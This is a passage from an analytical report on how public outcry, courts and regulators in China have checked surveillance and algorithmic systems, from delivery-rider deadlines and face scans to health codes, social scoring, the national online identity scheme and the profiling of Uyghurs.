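These four cases make press exposure and public outcry look like a more reliable check than they are. People remember them because they got results, and nobody has counted the outcries that didn't. Some of the rules were also coming anyway. South China Morning Post's *As facial recognition tech races ahead of regulation, Chinese residents grow nervous* reports that a spokesman for the national legislature said in 2019 that the authorities had already sped up work on a personal data law. The shop cameras are also a doubtful example of a check because the state's own broadcaster chose the targets.

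Publicity has also stopped a system outright, which none of the lawsuits over face scans did. The southern city of Dongguan planned to use facial recognition in public toilets to catch people who took too much paper, but suspended the plan after an outcry on social media, VICE World News reported. The stakes were low and the idea was easy to mock, so this case gives little reason to expect the same result for a police camera.

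### Lao Dongyan's compound

Lao Dongyan's dispute with her property manager began in March 2020, when posters appeared in the lifts of her Beijing compound. The posters asked every resident to download an app and submit face data for a new entry system, according to TechNode. Lao first raised her concerns about data security in the residents' group chat, Shen reports, and then sent legal letters. The manager then gave homeowners a choice.

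Lao did this more than a year before the Supreme People's Court gave residents a right to another means of entry. She had no judgment to cite, but the manager was dealing with a well-known critic. The previous autumn she had published an essay against face scans in the Beijing subway, and another of her articles had set off a wide discussion online by calling the abuse of face data "a deal with the devil". She told a Chinese news site that facial recognition spreads partly because companies exploit "the psychology of the silent majority".

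*Renwu*, the magazine that exposed the delivery algorithms, told her story in December 2020, after she had won. The article therefore could not have influenced the manager's decision, but it gave other residents an example to follow. In October 2020, the state-run tabloid Global Times had already covered similar disputes elsewhere, in *Facial recognition systems boycotted at some Chinese cities’ residential communities*. An expert interviewed for that article welcomed Hangzhou's draft ban on compulsory scans but pointed out that it would apply only in one city and only to property managers.

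Lawyers have used publicity deliberately. Fu Hualing, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told the *South China Morning Post* that he thought Guo Bing's suit against the safari park was meant to start a public discussion and get the government's attention. Before a judge had heard the case, posts about it drew more than 100 million views on Weibo, China's largest microblogging site.

### The delivery riders

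The delivery riders' case is the best test of what public outcry can achieve, because it has lasted six years and left an extensive written record. On 8 September 2020 *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on half a year of interviews with riders, station managers, police officers and social scientists. Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that translated the article into English, counted 3.16 million views of the original link on Weibo alone. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, so the criticism came from within the official press.

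The article explained that when a customer places an order, the platforms' software looks for a nearby rider who is already heading the right way, and usually builds up a batch of three to five orders for each rider. A rider with five orders has five pick-ups and five drop-offs. Even if each pick-up has to come before its own drop-off, those ten stops can be made in 113,400 different sequences, too many for a human dispatcher to compare. The software also estimates how long each delivery should take, and the estimate becomes the rider's deadline.

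A former station manager for Meituan, the largest platform, told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders kept up by speeding, running red lights and driving against the traffic. One rider in Shanghai estimated that he would deliver half as many orders if he obeyed the law. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this behaviour an "inverse algorithm". It probably led to even tighter deadlines, because software that learns from past trips will predict shorter delivery times when riders take illegal shortcuts.

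The accident figures are less conclusive. Chengdu's police recorded 196 accidents involving riders in 2018, with 155 casualties, but the number of riders was growing, and the figures do not separate riders with short deadlines from those with longer ones. *Renwu* had stronger evidence that managers shared the blame. When heavy rain overwhelmed the software, staff had to intervene, and a supervisor at Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, admitted that they did so in ways that made the work harder for riders.

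Both companies responded within a day. Ele.me let customers offer to wait an extra five or ten minutes, which many people saw as passing the problem to the customer. It also promised not to punish riders with good records for lateness, according to Sixth Tone. Meituan added an eight-minute buffer. These changes were a small reprieve, as Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) called them. State media then took up the story, and Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) repeated the finding that riders could be penalised for arriving one second late.

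On 10 November 2020 the CAC urged technology companies not to make consumers "prisoners" of algorithms, which Chuang takes as an echo of *Renwu*'s wording. The same day, the government published draft antitrust guidelines aimed at the big platforms. It was already turning against these companies, so it had its own reasons to let the story run. Riders had also been pressuring the platforms through strikes. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group, counted 10 strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019.

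### Five years to end a fine

The promises of September 2020 did not change much. A year later, riders told Seow and Zhang (2021), reporters for the news agency AFP, that the time limit still included the minutes a restaurant took to cook the food. One rider, Chen Mingqiang, said it was useless to complain.

In July 2021 the market regulator and six other bodies issued guidance telling delivery platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax deadlines where appropriate. Rules on recommendation algorithms from the CAC and three other agencies followed in March 2022. They are best known for letting users switch off personalised recommendations, but they also cover software that assigns work. Platforms must protect workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, hours and penalties. The rules don't specify a minimum delivery time or ban any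 kind of penalty, so a platform could formally comply and still fine its riders.

The same four agencies launched a campaign against harmful algorithms in November 2024. They told platforms to stop shortening delivery times in ways that led to more traffic violations and accidents, a practice *Renwu* had criticized four years earlier. A month later, Meituan announced that it would replace late fines with a points system by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). tech360.tv's *Meituan to End Late Delivery Penalty Amid Regulatory Crackdown on Algorithm Misuse* (2024) links the pledge to the campaign.

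Dao Insights' *Why did Meituan go viral for ditching late delivery fines for riders* offers another explanation, which is that competition for riders from the online retailer JD.com's new food delivery business pushed its rivals to treat riders better. But JD.com entered the market in early 2025, after Meituan had made its pledge, so this competition can't explain the pledge. It may help explain why Meituan kept the pledge and why Ele.me followed.

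In 2025 the CAC became more specific, with a trial list of what the algorithms of delivery, ride-hailing and freight platforms must not do. *多家平台取消超时罚款并上线“防疲劳”机制* (2026), in the official trade union newspaper *Workers' Daily*, reports that by May 2026 platforms had carried out 63 improvements, promised to comply with 139 requirements and accepted deadlines for another 125. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's delivery service, had stopped fining riders for lateness, while JD was still phasing its fines out. A CAC official complained that some platforms fixed only what suited them, or refused to change until their competitors did.

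The official trade union federation, the only one that Chinese law allows, also began negotiating over algorithms. Huanqiu's *饿了么举行年度协商算法恳谈会* (2025) describes the first such agreement, which Ele.me and rider representatives signed in Shanghai in April 2025. Nine riders asked about pay, including whether carrying a heavy order up the stairs of an old building should earn more than taking it up by lift in a new one. The agreement has 33 articles on matters such as pay, rest and safety. The head of Ele.me's union was also the company's Party secretary, so it is unclear how hard the union could push the company. By November 2026, 18 companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to Yicai Global's *China’s National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers* (2026).

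Riders may soon be able to challenge platforms' decisions individually under draft regulations that the labour ministry published on 8 October 2026. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) reports that companies would have to answer within 48 hours when a rider challenges their pay, hours, performance review or account ban, and that a person would have to review decisions such as bans. Platforms would also have to explain their algorithms to workers. Tang (2026), in *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*, adds that the draft covers minimum pay and arbitrary fines. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) expect that enforcement problems and financial pressure on platforms will limit the rules' effect.

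### Whether the work got easier

Ele.me and Meituan have replaced fines for late deliveries with point deductions. In *Food delivery platforms to do away with financial penalties, sparking debate* (Guo and Wang, 2025), Meituan rider Zhao Xuena says a lower score still reduces her wages because the system gives priority to riders with better scores. Another rider in the article felt less need to rush. Both could be right, since losing a few points hurts less than a fine but can cost a rider more if it keeps them from getting orders for weeks.

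Customers are another source of pressure. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese platforms. Customers who saw a courier's dot stop on the map tended to blame the courier, although the cause might be a slow kitchen or a locked gate. Some couriers therefore chose routes that looked good on the customer's screen over faster ones. The researchers recruited people through social media, so they cannot say how common this behaviour is.

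Platforms in Beijing, Suzhou and several other cities have begun adding the time delivery riders spend at red lights back to their deadlines. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) explains that Meituan's app combines live data from the traffic authorities with the rider's position and direction. Platforms will also assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour when they give customers an arrival time. At that speed a three-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes, so riders spend much of a typical deadline at restaurants, lifts and gates, where the red-light pause does not help. Meituan expects to cover more than a million of the country's more than 10 million riders by the end of 2026.

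Official accounts praise these changes but quote few people. Li Yipeng, a rider in Suzhou, says in both Sixth Tone's article and Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) that riders no longer need to run red lights. A Tianjin rider told Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. The extra time is a real concession, but the normal limit is not any longer than the one a Beijing rider described to *Renwu* in 2020. An industry report quoted in Huanqiu's *中物联2026即时物流报告* (2026) praised Taobao Flash Sale for cutting the average delivery time by five minutes. Some of that saving comes from gates that riders can open with a tap of their phones, which adds no burden for them.

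Accounts of riders' working hours differ widely. Since December 2024 Meituan has logged riders off after 12 hours of deliveries in a day. The company told *Workers' Daily* that riders average five to six hours and that only 0.54 percent reach the limit on a given day. One rider, Wan Denghui, had been logged off more than 200 times in little over a year. The limit counts only time with an order in hand, so riders can spend much longer on the street, and they can still switch to another platform. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 riders in smaller towns in southern China, reported by Huanqiu (2025), about three-quarters worked eight or nine hours a day including waiting, and 80 percent called the work moderately intense.

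*Running for Survival* (Yu, 2026) describes much worse conditions, based on a documentary about riders in Beijing. The full-time riders in the film worked more than ten hours a day, and some never took a day off. One with eight years' experience said an order that had paid more than 10 yuan before the pandemic now often paid three or four.

Average pay has apparently risen nonetheless. Caixin Global's *China’s Gig Economy Boom Cools, Widening a Blue-Collar Divide* (2026) reports an average of 8,325 yuan a month in 2025, after three years of 10.5 percent annual growth. That implies about 6,170 yuan in 2022, well below the 7,700 yuan that AFP reported for 2021, so the two averages probably cover different groups of riders.

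The documentary's figures don't fit the average either. At four yuan an order, a rider would need about 2,080 orders a month to earn the average of 8,325 yuan. Zhou Yunchuan, a Chongqing rider whom *Workers' Daily* describes as the local "order king", completes just over 2,000. Most riders cannot be matching him, so either the typical order pays well above four yuan or the official average leaves out many people who earn less. The share of riders who quit each month fell from 27.5 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025, perhaps because the job improved or because other jobs became harder to find.

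It seems that riders now face fewer fines and get more time in bad weather, that some also get more time at red lights, and that competition for orders still pushes many of them to hurry. It is unclear whether they earn more for the same work. The outcry of 2020 helped to produce two of the five outcomes, a changed practice for all users and a general rule for a sector, but getting rid of the fines took more than five years.

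### What the public thinks of face recognition

Vocal critics like Lao may not represent most people. VICE World News cites a 2019 survey of 6,154 people in which more than 70 percent worried that face recognition in public places would leak their personal data. In 2020 a government-backed task force on apps surveyed more than 20,000 people. About 94 percent had used face recognition, and about a third said that a leak or misuse of their face data had cost them money or violated their privacy, according to Caixin. Both surveys asked about harm, which tends to bring out worries. The high rate of use is weak evidence of approval, because many people had no other way to enter places that required it.

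Researchers who ask about acceptance get different results. In *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed 6,633 people online about whether they accepted the use of facial recognition in general. In China 67 percent did, compared with 50 percent in Britain, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since someone can like paying with their face and still worry about who stores the scan.

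Censorship makes survey answers harder to interpret, partly because people may hide their views. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested for this in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019) with a list experiment. They gave one group of Chinese respondents a list of harmless statements and another the same list plus a sensitive one about supporting the government. Each person said only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody revealed their view of the sensitive one, but the difference between the groups' averages gave the share who agreed with it. Support measured this way was about 25 percentage points lower than when the researchers asked directly.

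Their questions concerned the government, so the same discount need not apply to a question about shop cameras, because respondents have little reason to fear criticising a shop. High reported support for police cameras, however, may partly reflect caution.

Censorship also affects what people know. Chinese media report stolen face data and greedy property managers far more freely than police misuse of databases. A person could sincerely trust the police with their face data because they have never read about a case of misuse. Surveys are therefore better for comparing views of different commercial uses than for measuring consent to state surveillance.

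### What censors leave online

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, is the best-known study of which complaints survive censorship. In 2011 the researchers collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after they appeared, and later checked which had been removed. Censors had deleted about 13 percent. They deleted far more when a burst of posts concerned an event that might bring people into the streets, whether the posts attacked or supported the government. Harsh criticism of officials and policies often stayed up. In an experiment published in 2014, the researchers wrote their own posts and submitted them to 100 sites, with similar results.

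Later researchers have challenged the idea that the leadership tolerates criticism, and the original data are 15 years old. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky, in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), argue that most of the surviving criticism came from periods when the government had asked for comments on a policy. Outside those periods, they found, censors disliked criticism as much as calls for collective action. Blake Miller, in *The Limits of Commercialized Censorship in China*, studied leaked records from the company that runs Weibo and found that the company disobeyed about 16 percent of the government's orders, partly because it did not want to censor more strictly than its rival Tencent. Some criticism may therefore survive because a company wants to keep its users.

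The riders' case fits the original finding in one respect, since organisers have fared worse than critics. In February 2021, less than six months after *Renwu*'s article, Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who ran chat groups for thousands of colleagues and posted videos about their grievances. They accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that the authorities often use against activists. Chinese police may also be putting pressure on riders abroad. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *HungryPanda delivery riders allege threats from Chinese police over planned protests* (2026) reproduces an Australian report in which riders in Sydney say that police in China summoned or called their relatives to stop the riders protesting against a delivery company.

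The authorities can also censor criticism that doesn't call on people to organise. The documentary that Yu describes, released in April 2026 by a team at the magazine *Sanlian Life Weekly*, only interviewed riders about their lives, yet the authorities ordered it off the Chinese internet. Yu thinks its pessimism about the economy clashed with the official story of rising prosperity. This is plausible because censors also removed a 2023 video in which a 78-year-old woman showed how little food her monthly pension of 107 yuan could buy, according to Index on Censorship. But *Renwu*'s article was also bleak, and RealTime Mandarin, a newsletter on Chinese media, reports that it was only partly censored. The main difference may be timing, since the government was preparing to rein in the platforms in 2020 and was taking credit for having done so by 2026.

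Journalists who investigate officials take larger risks than those who investigate companies. China Media Project's *The Silenced Profession* (2026) reports that the journalist Li Wei'ao published 43 articles in the year to November 2025. Censors or platforms removed 10 of them, some within hours, and most of the 10 covered subjects such as official corruption, state-owned enterprises and sexual assault. One reporter's experience can't establish a national removal rate, and the count excludes stories that editors never approved.

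Even state media sometimes yield to public anger over commercial subjects. State television withdrew a short film it had made with Meituan, which presented delivery work as a path to freedom, after viewers called it disgusting, according to Yang in *China CCTV removes short film that ‘romanticises’ food delivery work*.

Lao argued in her subway essay of October 2019 that the government also controls any personal data a company holds, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian research group. On 29 January 2022 she wrote on Weibo that the authorities were using the pandemic as a pretext to control people with technology, including facial recognition. Censors deleted the post within 20 minutes. It is unclear which part they objected to, because the post also described an old man with a heart attack who could not get treatment until he had a Covid-19 test result.

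## Challenges to systems run by the state

Less than five months after censors deleted Lao's post about pandemic technology, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used a health app to keep people from protesting. This time state media attacked the officials, and the city punished five of them. Public anger has forced several local governments to back down like this, but it has had much less effect on systems that the central government runs or wants.

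### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the pandemic, almost everyone in China carried a health code, a QR code on their phone that was green, yellow or red. Red was meant for people with Covid-19 and their close contacts, and it shut them out of trains and most buildings. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* explains that local governments ran their own versions and linked each code to a named person, so a local official could change someone's colour. People also had to scan a second code when they entered shops, stations and offices, and this recorded their visit.

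In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Customers travelled to Zhengzhou to demand their money, and in June their Covid health codes began to turn red. *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022) reported that one of them had just tested negative. As a test, others scanned Zhengzhou venue codes from outside the city, and their health codes turned red too, Fortune (2022) reported. They could not have caught the virus in Zhengzhou, so this was good evidence that someone was using a list of customers to choose whose codes turned red.

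The financial news outlet Yicai and the *Southern Metropolis Daily* brought the story to national attention, and related hashtags drew tens of millions of views on Weibo. State media then joined the criticism. Xia Ke Dao, a commentary account linked to the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, called for those responsible to be held to account, whichever department they worked for. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, warned that abusing the codes would weaken public support for the fight against the virus. Both were defending a central policy against local officials who had damaged it, which made their criticism safe to publish.

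The codes of one Zhengzhou depositor and four of her relatives turned green again on 14 June, the day the press took up the story. On 22 June the city's anti-corruption authority announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of them in Zhengzhou. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the red codes were ordered by Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the city's Party commission for political and legal affairs, and Zhang Linlin, who led the city's Communist Youth League. Feng lost his Party title and his post, and Zhang was demoted. The three people who carried out the order received lesser punishments.

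Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that the announcement did not say how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, pointed out that the punishments were internal to the Party and left open the question of legal liability. A legal expert quoted in Caixin's *Did Henan Authorities Abuse Virus Controls to Stymie Swindled Bank Depositors?* (2022) thought the officials might have broken criminal law.

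The punishments may not have ended the practice. On 8 July nine depositors in different provinces told Sixth Tone that their codes had turned red again. According to *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), about 400 people had planned to gather in Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed a fault during a system upgrade. That is possible, but such a fault would be unlikely to affect these depositors in particular, and several saw their codes turn green within minutes of calling the city's hotline.

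Depositors protested in Zhengzhou again that month, outside the local branch of the central bank. Police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and dozens went to hospital, writes Patricia Thornton, a political scientist who has studied the protests. The next day the province's regulators said they would start repaying the smaller accounts. Two officials had lost their posts because of the outcry over the codes, but it took a street protest to get any savings back.

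### Taking the health code to court

At least one person, a Zhengzhou resident surnamed Xie, brought a case against the provincial health commission after her health code suddenly turned yellow, according to Caixin's *Henan Resident Sues Health Authorities Alleging Health Code Abuse* (2022). The yellow code had kept her from attending a court hearing about the demolition of her house. No ruling in her case appears to be public.

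She had a reasonable legal argument. A Chinese law article, *论健康码的法律属性* ("On the legal attributes of the health code"), treats the code as a chain of government decisions. Applying for a code resembles applying for a licence, generating its colour is an exercise of official discretion, and enforcing it is a form of coercion. The article concludes that a citizen could challenge any of the three in an administrative lawsuit. A changed colour is also easier to challenge than most surveillance, because the victim can see that it happened and when.

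Courts gave little help to people who sued the bodies that collected pandemic data on the state's behalf. Jia describes a woman in Shandong province who asked a pharmacy to delete her personal information. A court rejected her request in September 2022 because public health rules did not allow the deletion. A Beijing resident sued a residents' committee for infringing personal information rights and lost. The city's high court refused a retrial in April 2023, reasoning that the Civil Code imposes no liability for processing personal information to protect the public interest. That exception is broad enough to cover most of what such a committee does with residents' data.

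Homebuyers had also alleged that their health codes turned red to keep them away from hearings about unfinished flats, Phoebe Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The Zhengzhou announcement dealt only with the bank depositors, who had the advantage of being a large group with a test that anyone could repeat.

### What became of the data

The rules on health code data were fairly strict. In 2020 the CAC banned the use of pandemic data for other purposes. According to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*, a 2021 State Council document repeated the ban and required authorities to destroy the codes or handle them "properly" after the pandemic. The word "properly" gave local governments wide discretion.

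The central government dropped most health code checks in December 2022, when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy. Less than two weeks earlier, protests against the policy had broken out in several cities after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. This is the strongest case of public pressure making the central government withdraw a surveillance system, but the protests were not the only cause. The virus was already spreading faster than officials could trace it, and mass testing was draining local budgets. Police later detained some protesters.

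Experts soon called for the authorities to destroy or seal off the most sensitive data (Jin, 2022, *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code*). In February 2023 Guangdong province shut down several functions of its health code app and promised to delete the data behind them. The app kept running, so the debate continued, and Caixin's editorial *Disable China's 'Health Codes' as Soon as Possible* (2023) called for ending the codes altogether.

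The city of Wuxi went further in March, when it destroyed a billion records, closed 40 apps and held a ceremony to mark it. Gan, in *Chinese city claims to have destroyed 1 billion pieces of personal data*, notes that this was only a first batch. Yan Chunshui, an official in the city's data office, said that destroying data was one of the best ways to prevent leaks (Cang, 2023, *Wuxi city destroys COVID-related data to protect privacy*). Outsiders had to trust that the city had destroyed the records, much as Gu and Guo had to trust the companies they sued.

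Other places kept their Covid data or systems. Some regions planned to use the data for "digital governance", according to the *South China Morning Post*. Shanghai turned its health code into a general code for city services. City News Service's *Shanghai upgrades standards of city-level QR codes* (2023) lists public transport, medical insurance and cultural venues among its uses, and says hospital queues and internet café registration may be added. The central government left the choice to local officials, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023). Whether records of a resident's movements in 2021 still exist therefore depends on where they lived.

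### Scores in Suzhou and Hangzhou

Two cities had already tried to expand the health code. In May 2020 Hangzhou's health authorities proposed a permanent code that would give each resident a score out of 100, based on medical records, check-ups and habits such as smoking and exercise. The South China Morning Post reported that a mock-up showed a resident with 88 points, a turquoise code and a rank of 2,880 among 13.6 million people. Companies and neighbourhoods would also have had codes.

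People online imagined employers turning down applicants with poor scores. In a Weibo poll described in Sixth Tone's *City's Plan for Permanent 'Health Codes' Sparks Online Backlash*, 86 percent of about 6,600 voters opposed the plan. The poll was self-selected, so it is weak evidence of what Hangzhou's residents thought, but the city backed down. The health authorities had said they would finish the project in May or June. After the backlash, one of their officials called the score "only a design idea" and said there was no official plan to launch it, according to Pandaily's *Hangzhou Faces Backlash From Chinese Netizens Over Permanent Health Code Plan*.

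Hangzhou dropped a plan to rank people through its health code, which had drawn public objections, before building the system. A month earlier, it had quietly extended the existing code to hospital appointments, payments and prescriptions. Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou health code system streamlines hospital procedures* (2020) quotes a delighted patient, and letting people use the code to skip a queue caused no comparable outcry.

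On 3 September 2020, Suzhou, a city of about 10 million people, added a "civility code" to its official app. Users started with 1,000 points, lost points for offences such as jaywalking or drunk driving, and gained them for voluntary work. The city planned to add rubbish sorting and dining habits later. The police department said on social media that the score could serve as a "reference" for future warnings or punishments, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020).

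Critics called Suzhou's behavior-scoring code suffocating and a waste of time. Ding Jinkun, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that it was discriminatory and asked what the point was if a low score had no consequences. In Global Times' *Extra points for good behavior*, Liu Huawen, a scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said the dispute should make officials more careful about privacy. *Suzhou's controversial behavior scoring system triggers heated debate* (CGTN, 2020) reported that an official had promised the score would not affect anyone's bank credit, housing or job prospects. The city ended the trial after three days.

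After online criticism, Suzhou described its "civility code" as paused, though Global Voices' *A Chinese city withdraws 'civility code' following online criticism* (2020) calls this a withdrawal. Liu Weiwen, deputy director of the office in charge, said people had slightly misunderstood the code and that the city would introduce it once it was ready, according to Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on 'Civility Code' for Monitoring Residents*. Taking part would be voluntary, and about 5,000 people in one district had signed up by then. It is unclear whether the city ever brought the code back.

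Suzhou kept the idea behind it. In May 2022 the city issued a social credit plan for 2021 to 2025, which says Suzhou had long ranked first or second among cities of its level in national monitoring. Social credit is China's name for a set of government records and blacklists that track whether people and companies obey the law and pay their debts. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, the central government never planned a single score for each citizen. Local schemes that gave points for behaviour beyond what the law requires have ended or become voluntary. The critics in Suzhou were therefore pushing for a change the central government was already making, which probably made them easier to accommodate.

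### The national online identity scheme

The police ministry and the CAC, which run some of the country's most powerful systems, faced similar criticism in 2024. On 26 July they published draft rules for a national online identity service and invited comments for a month. Chinese platforms already have to verify users' identities, usually through a phone number or identity card. Under the new scheme, people prove their identity once, to a government app that scans their identity card and face. The app then issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that they can use to register elsewhere without giving their name.

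Confirming logins through a central state service has a privacy benefit, because a shopping app that never receives a person's identity number cannot leak it. The objection is that the scheme moves information from many companies to the state. The service could record which sites a person uses, and the government could suspend the number it issues, cutting the person off from many services at once.

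Lao was again among the most prominent critics. She compared the scheme to the health codes and wrote that it would be like installing a monitor on each person's online activity. She also doubted that it would stay voluntary. The health codes were a strong precedent, since people who did not want one were soon unable to enter supermarkets. Weibo removed her post while the ministries' public consultation was still open. Critics could still write to the ministries, but it was much harder for them to persuade each other in public.

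The final rules came out on 23 May 2025 and took effect on 15 July. They describe the service as voluntary, and platforms must offer the same service to people who prove their identity another way. Once someone has used a network number, the platform generally may not also ask for their name and identity number. These protections are useful, but the rules keep the central design, in which the police ministry and the CAC run the service. Four more bodies, including those in charge of health, culture and broadcasting, signed the final version, which suggests that the government wants people to use the number for much more than social media.

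Few people were using the identity number when the rules came out. According to official figures from May 2025, about 6 million of China's roughly 1.1 billion internet users had registered, and they had verified their identity about 12.5 million times, or roughly twice each. At that level of use, people lose nothing by opting out. The promise that using the number is voluntary will mean more if it still holds when hospitals, banks and the largest apps all accept it.

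### Suing the police over surveillance

The Administrative Litigation Law and the Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of it determine which acts of police surveillance a person can challenge in court.

| What the police did | Can the person sue? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fined or detained someone for a minor offence after a face match | Yes | The court reviews the punishment, and the face match is only one piece of evidence |
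| Refused to delete a face record from a routine identity check | Probably | The person has to know that the record exists |
| Searched a face database in a criminal investigation | No | The search falls under criminal procedure |
| Put up a network of cameras | Probably not | The cameras are not aimed at anyone in particular |
| Issued a local policy document that allows the searches | Only together with a suit over an act based on it | The court can refuse to rely on the document but cannot annul it |

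The last row shows the closest an administrative lawsuit comes to limiting a state agency's general use of a technology. The court can also suggest that the agency change the document. This power does not extend to formal regulations, so a police force that relies on a city or provincial regulation is better protected from such a challenge than one that relies on an internal policy.

Getting a case started used to be a major obstacle because courts could decline to take the papers. Since May 2015, courts have had to register any complaint that meets the formal requirements, or decide within seven days if they are unsure whether it does. They must give any refusal in writing, and the plaintiff can appeal. But a judge can still dismiss a registered case if the plaintiff has no direct interest in it or the law does not cover the police act. Plaintiffs also usually have only six months to sue,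 starting from the day they knew or should have known about the act.

Secrecy makes state-run systems harder to challenge in court. The police have to justify an act only after the plaintiff has identified it, and they rarely tell people that they have run a face search on them. Someone turned away at a railway station might suspect that a face match was the reason but be unable to prove it. Citizens can request government information, but agencies must withhold state secrets and may withhold records of how they enforce the law. Courts also hear cases involving state secrets in private.

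No known Chinese judgment limits how the police use facial recognition. Courts now publish far fewer judgments, so an unpublished one may exist, but the available evidence suggests that such suits are rare. In August 2023 Jia searched the national database of judgments for the name of the PIPL and found 165 entries, of which 83 were criminal cases, 50 were civil and only one was administrative. The database is not a representative sample, but the gap between administrative cases and the other two types is very large.

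Scandals about police data are handled differently from the one in Zhengzhou. Less than two weeks after the city punished its officials, a hacker offered to sell what seemed to be a Shanghai police database with details of up to a billion people. It may have been the largest leak of personal data in Chinese history. Weibo blocked the hashtag "data leak", and the Shanghai authorities gave no public explanation. Nobody could blame the leak on two local officials misusing a sound system, because the system itself had collected and lost the data.

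### When the centre overrules a province

The clearest limit on police powers came when the national legislative office objected to regulations in Gansu province and the Inner Mongolia region that let traffic police search phones. The searches were meant to help police find out who had been distracted before an accident. Drivers complained online about such searches. The office concluded that the regulations violated the freedom and privacy of correspondence, which Article 40 of China's constitution protects. By the time the office reported on the regulations in 2019, both places had removed the provisions.

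Anyone in China can ask this office to review a local regulation, even if they haven't been harmed by it, which makes it a better route than a lawsuit for challenging a general power. However, the office decides which requests to pursue, and Jia describes it as cautious because it is institutionally weak. It was in a strong position to object to the phone searches because they were unpopular, they mostly concerned minor road accidents, and the constitution has a provision about correspondence. The constitution has no equivalent provision about faces. The PIPL also explicitly allows cameras for public security, so a province whose police search for faces could cite a national law.

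The office checks whether provinces follow national law and Party policy, but nobody outside the leadership can use it to strike down a national law or policy. The punishments in Zhengzhou came from the Party's discipline system, which has the same limit. A resident can sometimes get a higher official to correct a lower one, but the online identity scheme is national policy, so there is no higher official to appeal to.

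### The profiling of Uyghurs

No domestic channel has worked for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group who live mainly in Xinjiang, in China's northwest. Jia lists profiling Uyghurs among the uses of China's surveillance technology, alongside finding fugitives in a crowd. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China far from Xinjiang, had run face recognition software 500,000 times in one month to check whether people were Uyghurs. Such software singles people out for their ethnicity and does not require their names.

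In Xinjiang the authorities combined cameras with checkpoints, phone searches and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there and described in 2019 how it fed a regional database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app prompted officers to investigate people who avoided their front door, used too much electricity or rarely spoke to their neighbours. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its mass internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

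The Administrative Litigation Law expressly covers restrictions on personal freedom, so these people formally had the right to sue, but detainees had no access to a court, and relatives who complained risked detention themselves. No Chinese court is known to have ordered a release from the camps or reviewed a decision by the platform.

The other channels did no better. Prosecutors in Xinjiang do enforce privacy law, but against ordinary offenders. Jia reports a 2023 case in which a man who had sold phone card data in an area run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps received eight months in prison and had to apologise in the provincial media. The CAC dropped its draft ban on using face recognition to analyse ethnicity. Public criticism was the most dangerous option. Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist in Beijing who ran a website about relations between Uyghurs and the Han majority,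 received a life sentence for separatism in 2014.

Pressure from abroad achieved a little more. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to police bodies in Xinjiang and to eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. In December 2020, after the research group IPVM and the *New York Times* found that Alibaba's cloud service offered software that could identify Uyghurs, the company said it was dismayed and had removed ethnic labels from its products. The Chinese government denies persecuting Uyghurs. It says the camps were voluntary training centres and that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019, but many former detainees went on to serve long prison sentences.

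## Russia, Hong Kong and Singapore compared

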